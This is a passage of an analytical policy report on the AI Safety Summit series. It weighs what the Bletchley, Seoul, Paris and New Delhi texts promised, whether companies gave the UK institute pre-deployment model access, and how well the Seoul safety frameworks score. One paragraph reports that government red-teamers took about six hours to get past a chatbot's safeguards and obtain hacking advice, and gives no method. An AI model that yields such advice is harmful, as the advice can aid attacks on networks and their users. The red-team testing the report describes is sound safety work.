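| Seoul, clause IV: withhold a model that is too risky | Low ("commit not to") | Depends on the thresholds the company publishes | None: the company assesses itself | Releasing a model that the company itself judged to be over its threshold |
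| Seoul, clause VII: be open about implementation | Low ("will", with exceptions) | Low | Low: home governments may receive details | Publishing nothing and giving no reason |

The coding takes some judgement, particularly for clause IV. That clause is vague on its own, but it could be among the most precise promises any AI company has made when read with a framework that contains measurable thresholds.

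### Four accounts of the Bletchley testing agreement

The most disputed promise of the summit series is about testing AI models before release. The smaller group of governments and AI companies, including Meta, discussed it on the second day at Bletchley. The British government published several accounts of the outcome that day. Under some of these accounts, but not others, a company that later refused to let British officials test a model would have broken the agreement.

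| Account | Key words | What a company promised, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak | A "historic agreement", with governments and companies testing models "before and after they are released" | To work with governments on testing its new models before release |
| Press release | A "plan" for testing, with "a role for governments" | To follow a plan whose steps the release does not list |
| Chair's summary | Participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release | To let governments lead the testing of its new models |
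| Session statement | Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing | Nothing definite |

Sunak's phrase comes from the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Earlier that day, he had used the words "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). To judge between the accounts, a reader needs the plan itself. According to the UK government's summary as chair, participants agreed a plan that was "set out in" the session statement, so Sunak, the press office and the drafter of the summary were all describing the same document.

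In that document, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing*, leaders acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their models. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside testing takes place, but only for models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta means the American government. Tests "should" happen before and after release. The only task with even a rough deadline was Britain's, which was to build its testing process in time for the models due in 2024.

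No company promises in the statement to give anyone a model. Such a promise would be easy to write: "Each company will give the UK institute access to every new frontier model at least 30 days before release." Abbott and colleagues observe that vagueness in international texts is generally a deliberate choice rather than poor drafting, and companies had an obvious reason to prefer it here.

The session statement is a chair's statement, so even this cautious version is Britain's own record. The companies' own words appear only in the press release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that good safety tests would take "a collective effort", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with the new institute, but neither mentioned access. Some governments were less enthusiastic. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's founding, and the Australian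 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

Some evidence supports a stronger reading. According to a later part of the chair's summary, companies "agreed that they would support" independent testing of their next models, and Britain "welcomed commitments" from them to allow testing before deployment. Ministers repeated both statements to the UK Parliament a week later. They had reason to be careful, because by convention a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament has to resign. But they did not name any company or model, or give a date. The session statement does not include the commitments that Britain welcomed, so if companies made them, they did so elsewhere.

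Journalists chose different versions. LBC's *Artificial friends, deadly robots and no more work* (2023) said that the institute "would be allowed to test" new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The Philippine *Inquirer*'s *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* came closest to the text, reporting an agreement "on the principle" that companies should assess models rigorously. By May 2024, Computer Weekly was reporting as fact that some firms had agreed to open up their models. Britain's AI safety institute (UK AISI) made a more modest claim on its own website, where *First AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that leaders and companies had agreed on "the importance of testing".

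### The promise made before the summit

The missing commitments probably date from a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, almost six months before Bletchley. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI there and got each to agree to let his government test their latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

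Other accounts support this, though they differ on which companies were involved. New Statesman (2023) reported in June that labs including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind would offer early access to new models. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also dates the commitment to before the summit, but attributes it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. At Bletchley, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which implies that they had already promised some access.

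The June wording refers to "early or priority" access, so a company can claim to have kept its promise by giving either. "Early" access suggests access before release, but "priority" access could mean being first in the queue on the day of release.

According to TIME, the government and the companies had negotiated these words but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the words meant. The government asked for the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can study the model's inner workings and copy it. The companies refused. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

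They still worried that employees of the companies could watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. In the compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They could instead ask for detailed help with a harmless virus, because a model that can give that help could also help with a dangerous virus.

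### Whether companies broke a promise

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not given the British institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, summarised the report in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models and only Google DeepMind had done so. The Center took this as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

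Politico's own claim about OpenAI and Meta was narrower. Citing four people close to the matter, it reported that both were about to launch new models and had not yet given the institute access, though they could still have done so. Its evidence against Anthropic was firmer, because Anthropic had already released its Claude 3 models in March without letting the institute test them first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said pre-deployment testing "is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

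Meta objected on different grounds. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His position annoyed people who had believed Sunak, but it is consistent with the session statement, which gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. Britain and the United States had just agreed to develop tests together, in a memorandum announced in the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

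Readers of the newsletter soon asked what promise the companies were supposed to have broken. One suspected that Politico's story had been exaggerated as it was passed along. Another thought the agreement was only the Bletchley session statement, which is "devoid of specific commitments". One of the newsletter's writers replied that there had probably been some kind of verbal agreement, and that the companies had broken its spirit but no specific written commitment. He conceded that if the session statement was the only agreement, they had broken nothing. He then rewrote the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

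People had a similar argument on another online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One participant remembered many policy specialists, including staff of the institute, saying that companies had made such commitments. He thought companies that knew of this belief had a duty to correct it if it was wrong. Others replied that a company negotiating with the British government would be reluctant to contradict the prime minister in public. That is a fair point, so the companies' silence is weak evidence either way.

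The most direct challenge to Politico's report came from a participant who claimed that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had told him privately that it was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. He gave no names and said that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more. A secondhand account from unnamed sources is weak evidence, but outsiders can compare it with what the institute was publishing.

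In February 2024, two months before Politico's story, UK AISI announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, so at least one company was cooperating. In May, UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular. It also described "real engagement" from leading companies following "the testing agreement at Bletchley", and promised more details later. If several companies had already handed over models, the institute would have had good reason to say so, unless confidentiality prevented it. Its public statements fit Politico's account slightly better than the rumour, but they don't settle the matter.

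On this evidence, no company broke the agreement recorded at Bletchley, because none had promised access in it. The companies' records on the earlier promise differ. Google DeepMind seems to have kept it. Anthropic probably fell short, at least with Claude 3, if Amodei agreed to what TIME describes. Anthropic's best defence is that "early or priority access" never had an agreed meaning. The report showed only that OpenAI had not yet given access to a model it had not yet released. There is no good evidence that Meta had made any promise except at Bletchley.

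The British government is also partly to blame, because "agreed to state-led testing" was not a fair summary of a text in which leaders recognised the importance of collaboration. Critics who accused companies of breaking the Bletchley agreement were relying on the government's description of it. They would have made a better case by citing the June announcement.

In the Seoul commitments, companies affirmed their commitment to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, but the text does not specify who should do it or when. Companies should also consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate" (clause I) and explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk, "if at all" (clause VIII). None of these clauses gives the British institute a right to see a model before release.

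### How much testing took place

Whatever the companies had promised, the institute later tested their models. In November 2024, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported evaluations of 16 models and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, observed that the institute had done this without a statutory basis.

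However, the figure of sixteen counts all models tested, whether before or after release. The institute regularly evaluates models that are already on the market, and its first published results, from April 2024, came entirely from such models. TIME identified at least three models tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini Ultra was probably the model in the institute's May report, since Google released it in February 2024. The OpenAI and Anthropic models came out after Politico's story. So by the end of 2024, all three companies whose leaders had met Sunak in Downing Street had given the institute at least one model before release.

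A better measure would be the share of new frontier models that the institute tested before release. Outsiders cannot calculate this because the institute does not publish a full list of its tests with dates. The three known cases show that early access was possible, but not that it was normal.

Access seems to have become more regular in the following years. UK AISI now advertises its pre-deployment access to leading models when recruiting staff. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reached agreements with the institute and shared frontier models with it for evaluation before deployment. Access was still not automatic. In 2025, for example, the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a public dispute over Google's safety commitments.

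The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, the sort of access Sunak could only hope for in 2023. The institute published findings six days after the announcement.

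Tests can be limited even when the institute has early access. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks and that, at least with the access the institute had at the time, some experiments were possible only inside the companies. The institute stresses that its tests are not "government safety certificates". It keeps many results private, so outsiders often cannot tell what it found or whether a company acted on it.

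Companies do show some signs of responding. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's simulated attacks on AI systems, told the New York Times that his team shares the problems it finds and that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. But Davies was describing his own team's work and did not say how many of the problems companies had fixed.

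The chair's summary promised "state-led" testing, which has not come about. The New York Times reported that in May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power and received no information on how companies train their leading models. The government had announced plans in 2024 to give it a basis in law. For now, the companies decide which models it sees and when. Irving told TIME that the institute has to stay on good terms with them, which he called "hard to avoid" under a purely voluntary system.

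## What outside observers concluded and by which standards

People can agree on what a summit text requires and still disagree about whether the summit succeeded. On the day of the Bletchley Declaration, the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, collected comments from seventeen specialists in its *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*. Elena Simperl of King's College London called the "continued emphasis on frontier models" worrying, because AI systems already in use were doing real harm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was pleased that so many countries had recognised the danger from frontier models. Both had read the Declaration correctly, but they disagreed about which dangers matter most.

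Two others disagreed about the Declaration's text. Anthony Cohn of Leeds thought it concentrated on distant risks from human-level AI, while Aldo Faisal of Imperial College was glad that it had moved away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Cohn is closer to right, since the Declaration's main resolution is about frontier AI. The text can't settle the dispute between Simperl and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* found the same split among the participants at Bletchley, who held three different views of what the problem was.

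Observers of the four summits have mostly used six standards.

| Standard | What the observer asks | What a good mark can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among rivals | Did the United States and China endorse the same text? | The text may ask nothing of either |
| Specific duties with deadlines | Who must do what, and by when? | The duties may be easy |
| Protection of rights | Do people gain any safeguard against surveillance, bias or wrongful loss of benefits? | Dangers from future models may get no attention |
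| Reduction of catastrophic risk | Are the most capable models less likely to cause a disaster? | Ordinary systems may go on doing harm |
| Lasting institutions | Will the work continue when the host loses interest? | A body can survive without achieving much |
| Inclusion of poorer countries | Did they help to shape the text, and will they gain from it? | A large membership may settle for a weak text |

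### Agreement among rivals

Bletchley did best on this standard. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, calls it a "remarkable feat" to get China, the EU and the United States to sign one declaration when they agreed on little else. It also reports that China's representative attended closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. China may therefore have been more involved than the British list of participants in the testing session suggests.

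Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the signatures showed "far more room for agreement than is often perceived". But he added that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps, and he hoped the Seoul summit would agree on international standards and monitoring. Fifteen months later he applied much the same test to Paris, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and found "deep fractures". (RUSI published the commentary but notes that the views are his own.)

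In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the Bletchley signatories that had not signed in Paris. He was still glad that Britain and the United States had refused, because he thought the text ignored the dangers of advanced AI. Someone who cares most about risk can therefore approve of a refusal that others would count as a failure to reach agreement.

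Observers also disagreed about what the American signature in New Delhi meant. Brookings suggested that it might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that it showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today. Both could be right. What the United States does next will be better evidence than its signature, and contributing to the projects in the declaration would support the Brookings reading.

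### Duties, and what to compare them with

Critics of Bletchley complained most often that it lacked specifics. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre that countries had agreed on principles without a roadmap for cooperation. He expected voluntary regulation to be insufficient and thought the Declaration lagged behind a recent American executive order that placed binding requirements on developers. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the outcome "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

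Observers received the Seoul company commitments more warmly because they had a deadline and required each company to publish a document. Yoshua Bengio called them "an important step forward" towards an international system for AI safety. Tech Monitor reported that Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected such efforts to "play a central role" in governance. Bengio also asked for other regulation, so citing him as a supporter of Seoul is incomplete without saying whether that regulation has arrived.

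Kak described the New Delhi Declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential". He said the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", and he wanted countries to build on them with binding law. Kak and Russell seem to want similar things, but they reached different verdicts because Kak judged the declaration against rules that would meaningfully protect the public, while Russell compared it with having no commitments.

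DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis, judges the declaration against both baselines. Komaitis faults it for lacking enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and any concrete way to address bias, surveillance or lost jobs. He points out that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either.

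### Rights and inclusion

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to Rishi Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they objected that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote dangers, when employers were already using algorithms to fire people and police were using discredited software to predict crime. The letter came before the Declaration, so it is evidence about the guest list and agenda rather than the result.

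Amnesty International, which signed that letter, also criticized the New Delhi summit. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Amnesty's Erika Guevara Rosas called the whole series of summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". Amnesty cited its own research in India, including a 2021 investigation of facial recognition in Hyderabad and a 2024 study of automated welfare decisions that cut thousands of people in Telangana off from benefits. These cases are good evidence that people need protection. But none of the four declarations is binding, so all fail Amnesty's test, and the test cannot show whether one was better than another.

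Comparing what rights groups asked for with what they got is more informative. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that a coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight. An outsider can check such a complaint line by line. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American rights group, similarly found that the outcomes avoided the question of "limits, responsibilities and remedies".

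Observers rated New Delhi better on inclusion, though mostly because of who attended. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) compares all four summits and describes the Bletchley signatories as dominated by richer countries. It describes the New Delhi group as more representative but calls the summit's commitments "operationally thin" and says they include little on how poorer countries would pay for computing power. (It gives the signatories as 75 per cent from the Global South and 35 per cent from the North, which adds up to 110, so the official list is a safer source.) DFRLab also thought that countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia had shaped the tone of the discussion, "if not yet the substance".

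### Catastrophic risk

Observers who worry most about catastrophe think the summits have got worse. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk at the Paris summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in "a back room". The French hosts may not be solely to blame for the wording of the summit statement, as he cites a report in *The Times* that the United States insisted it not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

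*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the New Delhi Declaration never refers to frontier AI. It also calls the new company commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul, where companies promised to withhold models that were too dangerous. Brookings reported that safety "still played a part", quoting the declaration's support for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Both accounts are accurate, because the quoted phrase is general enough that it could apply to a bank's chatbot or a frontier model.

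These observers measured how much attention governments gave the danger, not the danger itself. Attention is a reasonable substitute, since governments are unlikely to coordinate on a risk they refuse to discuss. However, attention at summits can fall while serious work continues elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the India summit back to Bletchley's goals and preferred separate, specialised channels for safety and security, beginning with the British and American institutes. If those channels work well, a summit that ignores frontier AI may do little harm.

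### The Oxford memos on lasting institutions

The most detailed defence of the early summits is Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo with thirty authors from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other organisations. It credits Bletchley and Seoul with focusing on the most capable AI systems, which no other forum did, and with keeping to a regular schedule without any formal structure. It also calls the summits a "forcing function", meaning that their fixed dates pushed governments and companies to do things they might otherwise have put off.

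Velasco and colleagues also claim that the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies. This effect would be important and easy for outsiders to miss, but the memo gives no example. Velasco and colleagues consulted organisers of earlier summits, who were well placed to know but also had reason to judge their own work favourably.

The memo warned that improvisation would not be enough for long. It recommended a small permanent staff, joint planning by successive hosts, and annual summits with technical meetings in between. It also proposed two tracks, one for governing advanced AI and another, open to more countries, for using AI in the public interest. It suggested fifteen countries and the EU as members of the core track, with none from Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues argue that a smaller group can reach agreements more easily and that other bodies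 already include poorer countries. Someone who values inclusion could reasonably see the smaller group as a step backwards.

Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different group of authors, found that the summits had grown but still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. This informality had made the series easy to start, but the paper concluded that it was now limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy.

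The first memo advised governments to name the hosts of the next three summits and start setting up a secretariat within six months. By the end of the New Delhi summit, thirteen months later, they had named two hosts, Switzerland for 2027 and the United Arab Emirates for 2028. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, so the hosts will do some joint planning. In July 2026 there was still no permanent secretariat.

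### Criteria stated before Paris

Most verdicts come after a summit, when observers can choose a standard that supports the opinion they already hold. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out criteria three weeks before the Paris summit. It said the summit should secure the future of the series, engage the United States and China at a senior level, and show progress on earlier safety commitments. The table divides the last criterion into the three projects the paper named.

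| GovAI's criterion | What GovAI hoped for | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of the series | A clear focus, a transparent way to choose hosts and a regular schedule | India became the next host, but the arrangements stayed informal | Partly met |
| US and Chinese engagement | Senior participation and renewed commitments from both | Vice President Vance attended but the United States refused to sign; China took part and signed | Met for attendance, half met for commitment |
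| Company safety frameworks | More signatories, especially Chinese ones, and progress reports to the summit | Four companies joined, two of them Chinese; presentations took place offsite | Partly met |
| International AI Safety Report | A presentation in Paris and renewed support from governments | The report appeared but got little attention; a 2026 edition followed | Mostly met |
| Network of safety institutes | Research results, new joint projects and regular public reports | Neither Ó hÉigeartaigh nor Wildeford mentions any | No evidence that it was met |

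Criteria written in advance still require judgement. Dennis and colleagues wanted "senior-level engagement", and the United States sent its vice president. If that criterion required him to support the process, the Paris summit did not meet it on the American side. Assessing Chinese participation also takes judgement, because neither of the Chinese companies that joined was among the three that GovAI had named as examples (Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance).

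Companies' performance was mixed. Wildeford praised new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, but noted that France's Mistral had not published the one it promised in Seoul. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a civil society tracker that found only six of the sixteen original signatories fully compliant after the deadline.

By these criteria, the Paris summit kept the series going but did much less to hold anyone to earlier promises. That judgement is narrower than Ó hÉigeartaigh's and easier to defend. The French government could still object that GovAI left out most of what France was trying to do. France planned five tracks, including jobs, culture and public-interest AI, and the table doesn't count the $400 million Current AI fund. A summit could also meet all of GovAI's criteria without making any model safer.

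Independent researchers, like journalists, can repeat a generous account of an agreement. One of GovAI's starting points was doubtful because Dennis and colleagues wrote that companies had agreed in Seoul to grant access for pre-deployment testing, which the Seoul text does not promise.

### How independent the observers are

Readers can learn a good deal about observers by asking who pays them, whether they campaign for a particular outcome, whether they had a part in the summit, and whether they have worked for the host.

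The Oxford memo of 2025 is a good test case because its author biographies include answers to several of these questions. Henry de Zoete, one of its four primary authors, was the British prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024. He led the government's work on Bletchley, helped set up its AI safety institute and was a lead negotiator for Seoul. The memo calls the first two summits successful, so he is partly judging his own work. Bengio, an author of both memos, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the 2025 memo counts among the summits' achievements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists Lucia Velasco, the lead author of both memos, as a contributor.

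The 2025 memo recommends including leading AI companies in the core track. Two of its authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would gain from this recommendation. The recommendation may still be sensible, since companies build the models.

The Oxford initiative also worked with a summit host, India. *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (Oxford Martin School, 2025) describes an event that India's IT ministry designated as an official part of the preparations. In the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, the initiative says it helped set the summit's agenda. GovAI had co-hosted a conference with the British safety institute on the company frameworks that it wanted the Paris summit to review. The Brookings commentators released a report to coincide with the New Delhi summit, attended it, and found that many of the discussions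 "resonated" with their recommendations.

Observers with these ties can still be right. De Zoete knows what governments asked for in private, which most critics do not. It makes sense to trust insiders more on how a negotiation worked than on how successful it was. Disclosure also helps, though it is often incomplete. Five of the Science Media Centre's seventeen experts did not reply when it asked about their interests, and Brookings tells readers that it has "a diverse array of funders", so they have to look elsewhere for names.

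Campaigners need the same scrutiny. The groups that wrote to Sunak were complaining partly about their own exclusion, which could have made them harsher but also meant they could criticise without risking an invitation.

An observer's record may be more revealing than their affiliation. Ó hÉigeartaigh praised Bletchley and condemned Paris for similar reasons, so his standard can lead to praise or criticism. Verdicts that go against an observer's interests deserve more weight. Russell wants binding law but conceded that voluntary commitments had some value. The 2026 Oxford memo criticised a series in which several of its authors had taken part.

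### Judging a forum by what comes later

Supporters often say it is too early to judge the summits by their texts. Komaitis writes that summits are "catalysts for what follows", and Velasco and colleagues argue that regular meetings turned the discussions at Bletchley into firm commitments in Seoul. This defence is serious because, although a critic could fairly say in November 2023 that Bletchley had produced no roadmap, six months later companies accepted a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and several met it. Supporters also say that such promises prepare the way for law.

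If supporters always count a disappointing summit as groundwork for the next, no result can ever be evidence that the series has failed. To make their defence testable, they have to name a later result and a date by which it should appear.

Some evidence already counts against the strongest version of the defence. In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues described each meeting as "building purposefully on previous achievements". Weeks later the Paris summit left the company frameworks off its main programme, and a year after that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI. Mistral's missing framework is another bad sign, because a deadline cannot force action if nobody minds when a company misses it, and Wildeford thought nobody minded. It would also count against the defence if companies would have written the same frameworks without any summit.

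Komaitis proposed judging the New Delhi declaration by whether it would influence the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance or end up as a ceremonial footnote. He found it striking that the declaration mentioned neither the Dialogue nor the UN's new scientific panel. Tanner and colleagues report that governments at the Dialogue's first meeting put capacity-building first, which had also been a theme in New Delhi. But the General Assembly had created the Dialogue before the New Delhi summit, and poorer countries had wanted this kind of help for years, so the similarity is weak evidence of the declaration's influence. A government proposal at the UN to adopt or fund one of the New Delhi projects, such as the Trusted AI Commons, would be stronger evidence. If no government has made one by the Dialogue's next session in May 2027, it will be hard to argue that the declaration was a catalyst for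 the UN's work.

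## Checking whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul company commitments are easier to check than most summit promises because the text named the companies, the document each had to produce and the deadline. Assessors have mostly started by listing the signatories, then decided what would count as keeping each promise, collected public evidence, given a score and, ideally, let the company reply. Every step, including listing the signatories, takes judgement.

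### How many companies published a framework

The most convenient record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 listed twelve companies with a published safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six more had signed the commitments without publishing one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, which is not a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

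Sixteen companies signed the commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Ten of the original sixteen had published frameworks (62.5 per cent), as had two of the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia, making twelve of all twenty (60 per cent). Dividing twelve by sixteen gives 75 per cent, which overstates the share that had published because it counts the frameworks from Magic and Nvidia but leaves all four later signatories out of the total.

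Someone could also reach 75 per cent honestly by counting the IBM and Samsung documents as frameworks, though that would be generous because the Seoul text asks for a framework "focused on severe risks". When the figure is cited, it helps to know which twelve companies it includes.

The count also depends on the date. An earlier copy of METR's list had eleven frameworks, because Nvidia had not yet published one, and it labelled xAI's document a draft. xAI released that draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. Assessors should say whether they accept a draft as meeting the commitment, because xAI was late only if they do not.

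Two years after Seoul, at least two of the original signatories had still not delivered their frameworks, the only document with a firm deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

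METR has an interest in the list being long, since it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them. That hardly matters here, because anyone can open the documents and count them.

### What the documents contain

A company can publish a framework that lacks elements listed in the Seoul text, such as thresholds and a promise to halt. METR has also recorded which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. Excluding Magic and Nvidia gives the figures for the original signatories.

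| Test | Original signatories that met it by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework on severe risks | 10 of 16 |
| Framework states when the company would stop a release | 9 of 16 |
| Framework sets capability thresholds | 8 of 16 |
| Framework states when the company would stop development as well as release | 6 of 16 |
| Company stopped when a model crossed its threshold | Outsiders cannot tell |

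Clause IV of the commitments covers both developing and deploying a model, so the test that six companies met matches it most closely. Cohere counts as having published a framework, although that framework has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting.

Even these counts are generous, because METR records only whether an element is present. It credits xAI with conditions for halting a release, but xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Other frameworks make exceptions for cost or for what competitors do, although Clause IV contains neither exception. Meta limits its protections against theft of its most dangerous models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". In February 2025 Google described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other companies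 did.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

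It can be true both that ten of the sixteen companies published a framework and that ten fell short of the commitments. If six companies fulfilled everything and ten had published, then four published a framework that did not satisfy the Midas Project. Its test is demanding, because a company fails whether it missed one element or ignored the deadline. The letter grades are more informative because they distinguish between these cases.

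### Why the median framework scores 18 per cent

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, has studied all twelve frameworks in much more detail, scoring them against 65 criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). In the paper's March 2026 revision, the scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

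The criteria come from an earlier paper that adapted risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 per cent if it partly covers it, 50 per cent if its coverage is moderately complete, and 100 per cent if it could hardly be better. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the exact line it disputes.

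One criterion is whether the company has described how much risk it will accept. Meta scored 75 per cent for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI scored 50 per cent because it set a threshold for misuse, of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but nothing comparable for loss of control. Another criterion is whether the company states the probability of harm as well as its size, and no company scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm would be too high.

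Most companies can therefore pass the yes-or-no test of publishing a framework, which takes only a few pages, while the typical framework earns less than a fifth of the marks. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practice in industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, a benchmark they call aspirational. Many of the lost marks are for things the Seoul text did not specifically require. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Companies also lost marks for tentative wording, because "we may consider" scores less than "we will".

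The 18 per cent figure is therefore not the share of the Seoul commitments that companies kept. The criterion closest to clause IV, which all the assessed companies had signed, is whether a company has a clear policy to stop if it cannot make a model safe enough. Scores on this criterion were poor. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, and most of the others scored 25 per cent or less.

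The 18 per cent figure also overstates the signatories' performance in one respect, because it leaves out companies with no framework to score. If the six original signatories without a framework each score zero, the median for all sixteen falls to 13 per cent.

To test the possible objection that no company could meet such a standard yet, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. This is good but not conclusive evidence that companies could do better, because 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. The researchers acknowledge that a company can more easily make ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out.

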